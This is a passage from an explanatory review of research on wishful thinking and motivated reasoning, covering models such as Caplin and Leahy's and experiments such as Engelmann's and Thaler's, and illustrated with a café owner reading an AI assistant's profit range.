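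These results count against the idea that every kind of vagueness helps people believe what they like. They don't directly contradict Dieckmann's results, because Keating and Fan varied the wording about expert agreement and never showed participants a numerical range. Keating and Fan also measured whether people argued back, trusted the source and changed their minds, rather than which values they thought likely. The second experiment was less powerful than its size suggests. Only 126 of the 591 participants disagreed with the message they saw, and average belief hardly moved, from 5.55 before the message to 5.59 afterwards.

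### Stakes that researchers assign and stakes that readers bring

Most of these researchers varied what people read. The preferences were already there, and the researchers measured them with questionnaires.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What readers brought with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dieckmann and colleagues | How clear the correct distribution was | Beliefs about global warming |
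| Kuhn | How the message stated the risk | Environmental attitudes |
| Sunstein and colleagues | Whether the news was good or bad | Climate beliefs and policy views |
| Han and colleagues | Single figure or range, in text or as a graph | Optimism |
| Keating and Fan | How far experts seemed to agree | Ego involvement and earlier beliefs |

A study of this kind can show the effect of each version if readers are assigned to versions at random. Suppose sceptics and believers who see only a range differ by 4 inches in the sea-level rise they expect, and those who also see a graph differ by 1 inch. The graph has then narrowed the gap by 3 inches. But the experiment doesn't explain why the gap existed, because sceptics and believers don't only want different things to be true. They have also read different newspapers, trust different experts and started with different estimates.

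Hart and colleagues suggest that some people focus on the ends of a range strategically, to influence political decisions. Someone who wants tighter rules on a chemical can say in a survey that the highest figure is right without believing it, just as the café owner might quote 60,000 euros to her bank.

Assigning the stake at random would remove the differences in background. In the extraversion experiment that Kunda reviewed, researchers did this by choosing at random which students would have a reason to see themselves as extraverts, but those students judged their own personalities rather than a forecast. A similar experiment could randomly assign people to play the café owner or her partner and ask them to interpret a range. But someone who plays the owner for ten minutes has no savings in the café and has not spent years wanting one, so the experiment might find a much smaller lean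 than a real owner would show.

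## Why would a wider range allow more wishful reading?

The café owner's wish for a high profit may explain why she leans towards the top of the range, but not why she would lean further if the assistant gave a wider one. If people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, as Kunda argues, a wider range should let them justify more wishful readings. Experiments with other kinds of vague evidence mostly support this, but they don't show how fast the bias grows as a range widens, because the researchers varied the clarity of pictures or feedback rather than the distance between two numbers.

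### Room to justify the answer

*Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes between factors that people think they should consider and factors that they want to consider but know they shouldn't. For the owner, the evidence about profits is the first kind of factor, and her desire for a café is the second. Hsee proposed that the second kind has more influence when the first kind is ambiguous, or "elastic". Two studies in different contexts found this pattern, and the results suggested that people were justifying their judgments to themselves.

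If the assistant had answered "20,000 euros", the owner could expect 35,000 only by disagreeing with it. If it had answered "0 to 40,000", she could expect 35,000 and still feel that she was following its advice. With "-20,000 to 60,000", she could expect even 55,000 and feel the same.

People seem to observe a similar limit when they pass on uncertain information. In four experiments, the values people reported depended on how vague their private information was, even when their incentives to misrepresent it stayed the same. They stretched the truth further when the figure they gave was easier to justify. A wide range could therefore also make it easier for the owner to exaggerate her prospects to the bank.

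Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested self-deception more directly. They asked participants to track a dot as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Someone who deliberately speeds up to look clever learns nothing about their intelligence, so they can take comfort from the result only if they treat their speed as something they merely observed. Participants deceived themselves in this way when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

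A bare range has precise limits but is otherwise vague, so it falls between those two kinds of feedback. The dot-tracking results therefore support the general idea better than they support any claim about width.

Wishful interpretation can also be useful. *In Praise of Vagueness* reports two laboratory studies and one conducted partly in the field, on mental acuity, physical strength and weight loss. Vague information sometimes helped people perform better than precise information did. The proposed explanation is that people interpreted the vague information as they wished, expected to do well and did better as a result. An owner who has already opened her café might likewise work harder if she expects 40,000 euros than if she expects 20,000. But her effort can't change the rent or the number of people who walk past, and the extra hope wouldn't have helped her decide whether to sign the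 lease.

### A price for pleasant beliefs

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) turns this idea into a mathematical economic model. In the model, people enjoy expecting good outcomes, but their beliefs are harder to sustain the further they depart from the evidence. The model doesn't specify how people distort their beliefs, which might involve selective memory or selective attention.

The penalty for departing from the source's forecast depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For each outcome, the measure takes the natural logarithm of the reader's probability divided by the source's, then averages these logarithms using the reader's probabilities as weights. Under the bell-shaped forecast assumed for the assistant, the chance of a profit above 30,000 euros is 34%. If the owner believes it is 50%, the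 divergence is about 0.05. If she believes it is 90%, the divergence is about 0.69. The second belief is three and a half times as far from 34% as the first, but its penalty is nearly thirteen times as large. The penalty becomes infinite if she gives any positive probability to an outcome to which the source gives zero probability.

Let m(s) be the probability that the source gives to a profit of s, p(s) the probability that the reader comes to believe, and g(s) the pleasure of expecting that profit. The reader's beliefs maximise

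sum of p(s) × g(s) - (1/θ) × sum of p(s) × ln(p(s) / m(s)).

The first sum is the pleasure and the second is the divergence. The number θ (theta) measures how easily the reader can move her beliefs away from the source's. If θ is close to zero, she believes the source, and if it is very large, she can believe almost anything.

At the maximum, she can't gain by moving a little probability from one profit to another. The net benefit of adding a little probability to any profit s must therefore be the same number, c, for every s:

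g(s) - (1/θ) × [ln(p(s) / m(s)) + 1] = c.

Solving for p(s) gives

p(s) proportional to m(s) × exp(θ × g(s)).

The reader starts from the source's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that is larger for more pleasant outcomes, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2008) reaches the same formula without assuming that people get pleasure from their beliefs. It starts from general requirements for how payoffs may distort probabilities, for example that impossible events must stay impossible and that adding the same amount to every payoff must change nothing. This version also covers pessimists, for whom the factor shrinks as outcomes get better. An earlier draft of *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2016) applied the penalty to how people interpret a new piece of information, and again obtained the formula for readers who start out thinking all outcomes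 equally likely. A first-time café owner who knows nothing about the trade might be such a reader.

### Uncertain outcomes and fair coins

The formula implies that wishes have little effect on a reader's beliefs about outcomes that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Caplin and Leahy give an example with one good and one bad outcome, in which a wish multiplies the odds of the good one by about 7.4. The reader then treats a 50% chance as 88%, a rise of 38 percentage points, but a 95% chance as only 99% and a 1% chance as only 7%.

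People who think this way have a reason to prefer uncertainty. In another of the model's examples, a person can do a chore now at a cost of 1 or put it off. If they wait, there is a 50% chance that they will be free next time and the chore will cost 0.5, and a 50% chance that they will be busy and it will cost 2. The true expected cost of waiting is 1.25, so they should do the chore now. But a wishful thinker comes to believe that the chance of being free is 82%, which lowers their estimate of the cost of waiting to 0.77, so they wait. By the same logic, the café owner may avoid asking the assistant which of its figures is most likely, because a clear answer would leave her less room for hope.

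However, a wide spread of outcomes doesn't always allow wishful reading. Caplin and Leahy note in a footnote that nobody knows how a fair coin will land, but someone who knows the coin is fair can hardly persuade themselves that heads is much more likely. In that case θ is very small. Similarly, if the owner knew for certain that exactly 21% of cafés like hers make a loss, she would face a wide range of outcomes but have little to reinterpret. Width should matter most when the reader is also unsure how likely the different values are, as when the assistant gives only a range.

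### Why the bias could grow faster than the range

The formula gives a simple result when the source's distribution is bell-shaped and each extra euro of profit is equally pleasant to expect. Let the source's distribution have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let g(s) = b × s, where b is the pleasure per euro. Then

p(s) is proportional to exp(-(s - μ)² / (2σ²) + θ × b × s).

Completing the square turns this into

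p(s) proportional to exp(-(s - μ - θ × b × σ²)² / (2σ²)).

This is a bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by θ × b × σ². Mayraz proves the same result. The variance, σ², is the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the width of the range doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the move.

Suppose the assistant had given the owner a 90% range of 0 to 40,000 euros, and her hopes had raised her best guess by 4,000 euros. The 4,000 figure is invented, but it fixes the strength of her wish, so we can use the formula to work out how she would read narrower or wider ranges.

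| 90% range (euros) | Owner's best guess | Lean | Chance of more than 30,000, by the forecast | Chance the owner believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 21,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 7% |
| 0 to 40,000 | 24,000 | 0.2 | 21% | 31% |
| -20,000 to 60,000 | 36,000 | 0.4 | 34% | 60% |

With the full range, her best guess rises by 16,000 euros and passes the 30,000 she needs to live on. She signs the lease, although the same wish would not have persuaded her to sign after either narrower forecast. Some of the rise in the last column is not due to her wish, because a wider forecast centred on 20,000 does give her a better chance of passing 30,000. But the part her wish adds grows from 10 percentage points to 26.

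The growth is rapid because a constant preference per euro compounds over a wider range. In this example, she overestimates the likelihood of a profit figure, relative to one 10,000 euros lower, by a factor of about 1.3. The top of the 0 to 40,000 range therefore seems to her about three times as likely as the bottom, though the two are equally likely under the forecast. Across the full range, which is twice as wide, the top seems nearly nine times as likely as the bottom.

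The result doesn't depend much on the bell shape. If the owner started out thinking all values inside the range were equally likely, the same wish would raise her average by about 3,500 euros for the narrower range and 13,400 for the wider one, which is still almost four times as much.

What she wishes for matters more. She may only want to pass the 30,000 that lets her give up her job, and not care whether she gets 35,000 or 55,000. If this wish doubles the odds she gives to passing 30,000, her estimate rises from 21% to 34% with the range of 0 to 40,000, and from 34% to 51% with the full range. She still signs, but only just, and the distortion is only slightly larger with the wider range.

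Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a broader family of penalties and find that beliefs still tilt towards pleasant outcomes. With one of these penalties, the modified chi-squared distance, the average again moves in proportion to the variance if the penalty is strong enough. Others allow a reader to give bad outcomes zero probability, so an owner could stop believing that a loss was possible. The original formula rules this out because it can make bad outcomes seem less likely but not impossible.

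The formula moves the whole curve upwards, which differs from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The owner who expects 36,000 also believes that she has a 16% chance of making more than 60,000, compared with 5% in the forecast. Someone who seizes on 60,000 because the assistant mentioned it would probably see less chance of exceeding it. The formula also gives absurd results for very wide ranges. Doubling the range twice more would stretch it from -140,000 to 180,000 euros and put the owner's best guess at 276,000, well above it.

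### Shocks, losses and unclear patterns

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested wishful thinking in five experiments with 1,714 participants in total, using stakes that the researchers assigned.

In each round of the first experiment, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. The researchers told them beforehand which tilt was dangerous, meaning that it carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Participants had reason to report what they saw, because their answers didn't affect the shock and correct ones could earn money. The researchers measured wishful thinking by how much less often participants were right about dangerous patterns than about harmless ones.

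The next three experiments used losses of money instead of shocks. In one, participants had to combine eight tilted patterns shown in quick succession, and in another they had to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Feared outcome | Lower accuracy for dangerous patterns (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
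| 2 | 221 | One tilted pattern | Loss of money | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight tilted patterns | Loss of money | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Red and blue dots | Loss of money | 8.5 |

Participants averaged 78.1% accuracy on harmless patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. Each tilt or colour was dangerous in some rounds and harmless in others, so a general habit of answering "left" or "red" can't explain the difference. The design also addresses the possibility that people sensibly rely more on what they already believed when the evidence is weak, since participants had no reason to expect dangerous patterns to be rarer than harmless ones.

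Ambiguity increased the bias in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.4 percentage points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. In the second experiment, the gap was about 9 points larger for the harder patterns. The increases were smaller in the other two experiments. The gap grew by about 2 points from the easier half of the patterns to the harder half in the third, and by about 1 point per level of difficulty in the fourth. Engelmann and colleagues caution that the effects vary so much by setting that they are unlikely to predict the size of the bias in any particular application.

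This is good evidence that wishes have more influence when information is unclear, but it can't confirm the fourfold growth in the table of café forecasts. The study did not measure its levels of difficulty in units of variance, and judging stripes that are hard to see is a different task from reading the assistant's two clearly visible numbers.

People also differed consistently in how biased they were. The correlation between each person's bias in one half of the rounds and their bias in the other half was about 0.5. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse. If people differ in the same way when they read ranges, a wide range may be harmless for many users and quite misleading for a few.

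### Hoping for a gain

The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, compared fear of a loss with hope for a gain. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared. The possible final earnings were the same for both groups. Participants who faced losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 percentage points. Those who hoped for gains were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought no gain, so if anything they were pessimistic.

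The pessimism may have been a form of insurance, since a participant who reports no gain can at least collect the accuracy bonus if that turns out to be true. Consistent with this, the effect was small and not statistically significant among participants who described themselves as risk-loving. It was also weaker among those who reported strong emotions.

Earlier experiments on wishful thinking about money had also produced weak results. Engelmann and colleagues report that an unpublished experiment by Mayraz found wishful thinking, but that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found apparent pessimism when they tried to replicate it. Coutts found wishful thinking in one task out of three. Barron found no sign that people gave more weight to good news than to bad when they estimated their chances of winning a prize.

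Other findings are more favourable to the theory. Mayraz cites an experiment by Klein and Kunda in which people rated a player in a history quiz more highly if they expected the player to be a teammate rather than an opponent. Caplin and Leahy cite a survey of Japanese companies by Ito, in which exporters tended to expect the yen to fall further than importers did. A weak yen helps exporters, so each group's forecasts suited its interests, but the two groups may also have followed different news.

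The effect of people's wishes also depends on what they are asked. Engelmann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which combined the results of many earlier studies and found that people's wishes affected their predictions. It did not find the same effect on how confident people were or what probabilities they stated. The café owner might therefore predict that she will make 40,000 but still give a sensible estimate of the chance that she will make more than 30,000. If her decision depends on that estimate, her optimistic prediction may do no harm.

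But the shock experiment found the bias in stated confidence as well as in simple left-or-right answers, even though it paid participants to report their confidence honestly. The results may differ because its participants feared something. If so, an owner who hopes for a comfortable income may read the assistant's range soberly, while one who has already signed the lease and fears the -20,000 may convince herself that it won't happen.

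In Mayraz's version of the formula, beliefs also depend on what a person has decided to do. In one example, the chance of sunshine is one in three. A picnic is worth 1 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and staying at home is worth 0.5 either way. An optimist who has decided on the picnic believes the chance of sunshine is two in three, so the picnic seems the better choice. If the same optimist has decided to stay at home, the weather doesn't affect the payoff, so the believed chance stays at one in three and staying at home seems the better choice. Caplin and Leahy cite an old racetrack study by Knox and Inkster that fits this pattern. Bettors who had just placed a bet gave their horse better odds than bettors still waiting in line did. An owner who consults the assistant before choosing her premises may therefore read the answer more soberly than one who consults it afterwards.

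### Larger stakes and payment for accuracy

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against the money they could lose by being wrong. In that model, the bias should grow when the feared outcome is worse and shrink when correct answers pay more, but their results gave little support to either prediction.

In the second experiment, participants could lose 10p in some rounds and £5 in others. The larger loss made them more anxious (an average of 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.39), but it raised wishful thinking by only about 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is also a problem for the Caplin and Leahy formula, in which the tilt depends on the difference in pleasure between outcomes. Under the formula, a fifty-fold increase in the loss should have had a much larger effect unless people mind losing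 £5 only slightly more than losing 10p.

Payment for accuracy had no detectable effect on the bias in the first three experiments, although the bonus for a correct answer was up to 200 times larger in some rounds than in others. Participants took longer and reported concentrating harder when more money was at stake, so they did notice it. In the second experiment, wishful thinking about dangerous patterns cost them an expected 87p in the high-bonus rounds, or about ten minutes' pay on the recruitment website.

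The bonus's failure to help counts mainly against theories in which people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the harm from bad decisions, such as an influential one by Brunnermeier and Parker. In Caplin and Leahy's model, the only penalty is for departing from the evidence, and the agent ignores the later consequences of a mistake, so the model doesn't predict that a bonus would help.

The dots gave a different result because participants could count them. Many of those who sometimes counted did better when the bonus was high, and their wishful thinking fell. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and the higher bonus did not reduce their bias. Participants chose whether to count, so those who always did may have been more careful to begin with.

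The café owner is in much the same position as a participant who has seen one brief flash. She has a lot of money at stake, but rereading "between -20,000 and 60,000 euros" gives her no new information. Worrying about her savings might help if it led her to ask for the previous tenant's accounts or to stand outside and count passers-by.

Engelmann and colleagues propose a revised model to fit these results. In it, people can deceive themselves with no penalty up to a certain limit, but cannot do so beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit. Bigger losses and bonuses make no difference unless they lead people to collect better evidence. This matches Hsee's account rather well, because people deceive themselves only as far as they can justify.

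The two models could imply different advice for the café owner about width. Suppose the limit in the revised model is a fixed share of the distance from the centre of the range to its end. An owner who moves 4,000 euros up the range of 0 to 40,000 would move 8,000 up the full range, rather than 16,000. Her best guess would be 28,000 and she would put her chance of passing 30,000 at about 47%, so she would not sign. Her lean would be 0.2 in both cases. An experiment could distinguish the two models by showing the same people ranges of different widths and checking whether the lean stays constant or rises with the width.

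## Could sound reasoning produce the same pattern?

Suppose neither the café owner nor her partner is hoping for a particular result. She has costed the business line by line and talked to people who run similar cafés, and she expects a profit of about 40,000 euros. He has watched two cafés on the same street close, and he expects to break even. When the assistant answers "between -20,000 and 60,000 euros", neither has much reason to change their mind because both estimates fall within the range, so she stays in the upper half and he stays in the lower half. This would look like selective reading to an observer, although both are relying on evidence they had before the assistant answered.

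### Two honest readers of the same range

Bayes' rule describes how a sound reasoner combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. For each possible profit, the reasoner multiplies the probability they gave it beforehand by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the earlier beliefs and the evidence both follow bell curves, so does the result, and its centre is a weighted average:

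new estimate = (1 - w) × earlier estimate + w × centre of the range,

where w = a² / (a² + s²).

Here a is the standard deviation of the reader's earlier beliefs, and s is the standard deviation of the source's forecast. The range gets more weight when the reader is unsure and less when the range is wide.

Suppose the owner's initial estimate is 40,000 euros and the partner's is 0, each with a standard deviation of 10,000. The assistant's forecast has a standard deviation of about 24,300, so w is about 0.14. The table compares that forecast with two narrower ones. All three are centred on 20,000.

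| 90% range (euros) | Weight on the range | Owner's estimate | Partner's estimate | Owner's chance of passing 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast yet | 0% | 40,000 | 0 | 84% |
| -20,000 to 60,000 | 14% | 37,100 | 2,900 | 78% |
| 0 to 40,000 | 40% | 31,900 | 8,100 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 73% | 25,400 | 14,600 | 19% |

The couple's estimates start 40,000 euros apart. The widest range leaves them about 34,000 apart, and a range half as wide leaves them about 24,000 apart. The owner would decide against signing the lease only with the narrowest range. If the couple treated every value in the widest range as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible, their estimates would hardly move, ending at about 39,400 and 600.

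After the widest range, both have a lean of 0.43, although neither has read it selectively.

The calculation doesn't show that their starting points were reasonable. If the owner had admitted to twice as much uncertainty about her own estimate, the widest range would have brought her down to 31,900 instead of 37,100. She may also have arrived at 40,000 by wishful thinking months ago and now be updating correctly from that estimate.

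We can't tell from her final estimate which of these happened. In Caplin and Leahy's formula for wishful beliefs, the reader multiplies the source's probabilities by a factor that rises with how pleasant each outcome is. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies them by her earlier beliefs. If the two multipliers have the same shape, the results are identical. Sound reasoning can also make the bias grow rapidly with width. Doubling the width of the range roughly quadruples a sound reader's distance from the centre too, as long as the range is much narrower than her own uncertainty. The two accounts differ for wide ranges, because a sound reader with bell-shaped beliefs never ends up further from the centre than she started, whereas the wishful formula has no such limit.

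### Why random assignment may not be enough

Researchers call this an observational equivalence problem, because two different causes predict the same observations. Experiments don't automatically solve it. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two standard designs. In one, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, and the researchers randomly vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, everyone reads the same information, and the researchers randomly vary which party endorses it. Both designs assume excludability, meaning that the random assignment affects people's reasoning only through their motivation. Tappin and colleagues argue that the assignment often changes other things that affect reasoning too.

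Suppose the owner receives one of two market studies with identical methods. One predicts a profit of 45,000 euros and the other a loss of 25,000. If she finds fault only with the second, she may be protecting her hopes. But if she had good reason to expect a profit of 40,000, she should suspect a mistake in a study that comes out 65,000 lower. An experimenter who switches the result therefore changes how believable the study is as well as how welcome it is. Experiments that switch a party's endorsement have the same flaw, since people may trust their own party because they have found it reliable.

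The objection applies at least as strongly to research on ranges. Dieckmann and colleagues linked participants' readings of ranges to views they already held, and a climate sceptic who favours the low end of a sea-level forecast may be doing what the honest café owner does. A graph of the correct distribution weakened the effect, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the graph gave readers clearer evidence, which should bring sound reasoners closer together too.

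One response is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, and some did so without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased ratings. But a questionnaire can't fully separate the two, since supporting a policy may lead people to think it works, and vice versa.

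### Messages with nothing to learn from

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment that made earlier beliefs irrelevant. He asked 987 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was either higher or lower than their figure, and had to judge whether it came from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong.

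Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower should expect each source to send a "higher" message half of the time, so the message contains no information about which source sent it. If participants trust a "higher" message more than a "lower" one, their earlier beliefs can't be the reason.

Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, and ratings on neutral topics fell in between. Participants also tended to revise their own figures away from the average answer, so even uninformative messages pushed people further apart. Thaler checked whether lopsided beliefs or misreported figures could explain the result and concluded that they were unlikely to. A second experiment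 a year later confirmed the findings.

This is the best answer to the objection, though the effect is moderate and the task is artificial. Participants judged whether a message was true, not which values inside a range were likely.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used more realistic information and found less bias. It tested whether the order of information affects people's final beliefs, which should not happen if they reason soundly. Participants saw real endorsements of American ballot proposals and reasons for or against the proposals, with the endorsement either first or last. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the endorsement should matter more when it comes first.

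It did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. Yet participants showed the usual signs of partisan bias. They found reasons more persuasive when they already agreed with them, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason. Little and Nunnari point out that a rational person who believes their own party backs better policies would behave the same way.

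### Are numerate people the most biased?

The best-known claim about motivated reasoning and numbers comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan and colleagues, 2017). If it were true, the users best able to understand an AI assistant's forecast would also be the best at distorting it to fit their views. Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results and asked what it implied. One version showed how many patients got better or worse with and without a skin cream. The other used the same numbers for crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

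Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers in their table so that both common shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 300 patients who used the cream improved, as did 80 of 100 who didn't. More users improved than got worse, and more users than non-users improved, so either shortcut would lead a reader to think the cream works. But only 67% of users improved, compared with 80% of non-users, so the cream seems to do harm.

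Among roughly the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the handgun ban. Numeracy helped people read the handgun table mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate were also the most divided. The proposed explanation was that numerate people accept their first impression if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't.

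Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their plan and then repeated the test. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, report that this large replication did not reproduce the numeracy finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the replication's results as mixed, along with those of two other studies. They also count one successful replication by an independent team and six failures.

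Kahan and Peters had suggested that the failures were due to small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, on five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. The pattern was reversed on gun control, where a welcome answer raised accuracy by about 19 points among the less numerate half and by only about 2 points among the more numerate half.

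The study also tested the objection about earlier beliefs. When the researchers controlled for participants' earlier beliefs, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Earlier beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This suggests that earlier beliefs don't explain the whole bias, but a survey question measures beliefs imperfectly, and whatever it misses may show up as an effect of identity.

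Some people may also have answered with what they thought was true, all things considered, when the researchers had asked what the table showed. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) raise this possibility in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*. They gave 1,202 participants several such tables, and the answers tended to fit participants' politics, regardless of their numeracy and of how hard the table was to read.

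Results from other tests of reasoning ability also conflict with the original claim. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with those that unbiased updating would have produced, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to that standard. In two experiments on climate change, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked participants to evaluate arguments in a partisan way, but this did not make the more sophisticated participants more polarised (*Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*). So there is little reason to expect the most numerate users to read a range most selectively.

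### Good news and bad news

A second dispute is over whether people learn more from good news than from bad, as in the climate study by Sunstein and colleagues. Thaler lists that study among those that don't fully rule out Bayesian updating. In the standard version of the task, participants estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery. They then learn how common the event is among people like them and estimate their own chance again. They usually change their estimate more when the news is better than they expected.

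Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, respond to three criticisms by Shah and colleagues. The first is that researchers may mistake good news for bad. Someone in a safe neighbourhood may put her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%. Learning that the average is 30% is good news for her, but researchers who compare 30% with her own 10% will record it as bad. She will then seem to be ignoring a warning when she sensibly doesn't raise her estimate. Garrett and Sharot reply that two earlier studies had also asked participants about the average risk, and that the asymmetry remained because few cases were misclassified.

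The second criticism came from a simulation in which 52 imaginary people followed Bayes' rule and still seemed to favour good news. Of these people, 93% had evidence that their own risk was below average. Garrett and Sharot measured this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is 1 when a person's circumstances leave their risk at the average. The mean ratio was 0.70 in the simulation but 1.12 among 32 real participants. A ratio close to 1 should produce no asymmetry in a sound reasoner. The real participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news.

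Shah and colleagues had also found that people responded more to bad news about pleasant events, which is the opposite of optimism. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to the choice of events, most of which had low base rates (the share of people who experience them). When most of the true figures are low, guesses that are too high tend to be further off than guesses that are too low, so they leave more room for correction. Simulated participants who moved a random distance towards the true figure showed a false asymmetry in all 1,000 runs with the original lists, but in only about 5% of runs when the figures were centred on 50%. A new experiment with balanced lists found optimism about both pleasant and unpleasant events.

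However, Hutmacher and his co-authors cite a 2022 paper by Burton and colleagues that again attributes the asymmetry to experimental design. They also describe a proposal that wishes affect how people evaluate evidence, but never how they then use it to update their beliefs. On that view, the café owner could misjudge which profits the assistant considers likely, then correctly combine her misreading with her earlier beliefs.

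An experiment in Barron's *Belief updating* (2020) avoided many of these difficulties by telling participants the probabilities at the start. A computer chose one of two urns, and the chance of each ranged from one in six to five in six. One urn contained five blue balls and three red, and the other three blue and five red. Participants saw five draws and, after each one, estimated the chance that each urn had been chosen. For some participants, one urn carried a larger bonus.

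This task has a right answer that anyone can calculate. If the urns start out equally likely, one blue ball raises the chance of the mostly blue urn to 5/8, or 62.5%. On average, participants updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires and gave good news no more weight than bad. There was also no sizeable subgroup of optimists.

Barron's result counts against the idea that a financial stake always distorts beliefs. But his participants knew exactly how much evidence each ball provided, whereas the café owner has to guess how likely the assistant thinks a profit of 60,000 euros is. Hsee's work suggests that people need some vagueness to justify a wishful belief, and there was very little in the urn task.

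### Where the two explanations disagree

Differences in earlier beliefs and differences in wishes predict the same thing in most everyday situations, but not in a few special cases.

| Case | If only earlier beliefs matter | If wishes matter too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers with the same earlier beliefs but opposite stakes | They read the range alike | Each leans towards their own congenial end |
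| A reader with no earlier opinion | Stays near the centre at any width | Moves further from the centre as the range widens |
| An owner who starts at 40,000 euros | Moves towards 20,000, or hardly moves | May move above 40,000 |
| A reader who learns of the stake only after reading the range | Ends where they would have ended anyway | Leans less than if they had known beforehand |

The first case is the most useful because researchers can create it by assigning stakes at random. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only experiments that manipulate people's wishes can separate the two accounts in politics, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

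None of the studies of numerical ranges described so far assigned the stake at random, so sound reasoning from different beliefs could explain their results. The evidence that avoids this problem comes from other tasks. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues and in the dot-tracking experiment, the researchers decided which answer was welcome, so earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the bias.

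Little and Nunnari's second experiment is closer to ordinary reading. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a ballot proposal and gave them four pieces of information about it. When participants learned their side only after reading, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposal. When they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone eventually had the same kinds of information and wrote an argument, so the extra difference probably arose during reading.

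These participants had a motive to look for useful points, which is not quite the same as wanting the proposal to be good. The café owner may have both motives. If she asks the assistant about profits the day before she presents her plan to the bank, she already knows which side she has to argue. Having to persuade the bank could affect how she reads the range, even if she would be just as happy to keep her present job.

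## Do lists of scenarios invite the same selection?

An assistant that is unsure about the café may describe several scenarios instead of giving two numbers. In one, office workers fill the place at lunchtime and the owner makes 60,000 euros. In another, she builds a steady local trade and makes 20,000. In the last, a chain opens across the street and she loses 20,000. The figures match the earlier range, but she no longer has to pick a number within it, because she can adopt the story about the office workers.

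Researchers have studied how people combine conflicting forecasts, how they respond when several AI advisers disagree, and how patients react to best-case and worst-case prognoses. This work provides very little direct evidence that people choose the scenario they want to be true.

### Choosing a story needs no arithmetic

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about numbers from uncertainty about facts, where one of several separate possibilities is true. Someone who is unsure about a number can settle on a value in between, but there is no midpoint between a street with a rival café and a street without one. A list of possible facts may also need a "none of the above" item, whose probability is hard to estimate. The café list has no such item, so it doesn't cover other things that might happen, such as the owner falling ill in the second month.

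Lists of scenarios often come without probabilities, so a reader may treat the scenarios as equally likely. Suppose each café scenario stands for the results closest to it. Under the bell-shaped forecast assumed for the assistant, the best and worst scenarios each have a chance of about 20%, and the middle one about 60%. A reader who gives each a one-in-three chance overestimates the chances of both the best and the worst, much as a reader who puts too much weight on the ends of the range does.

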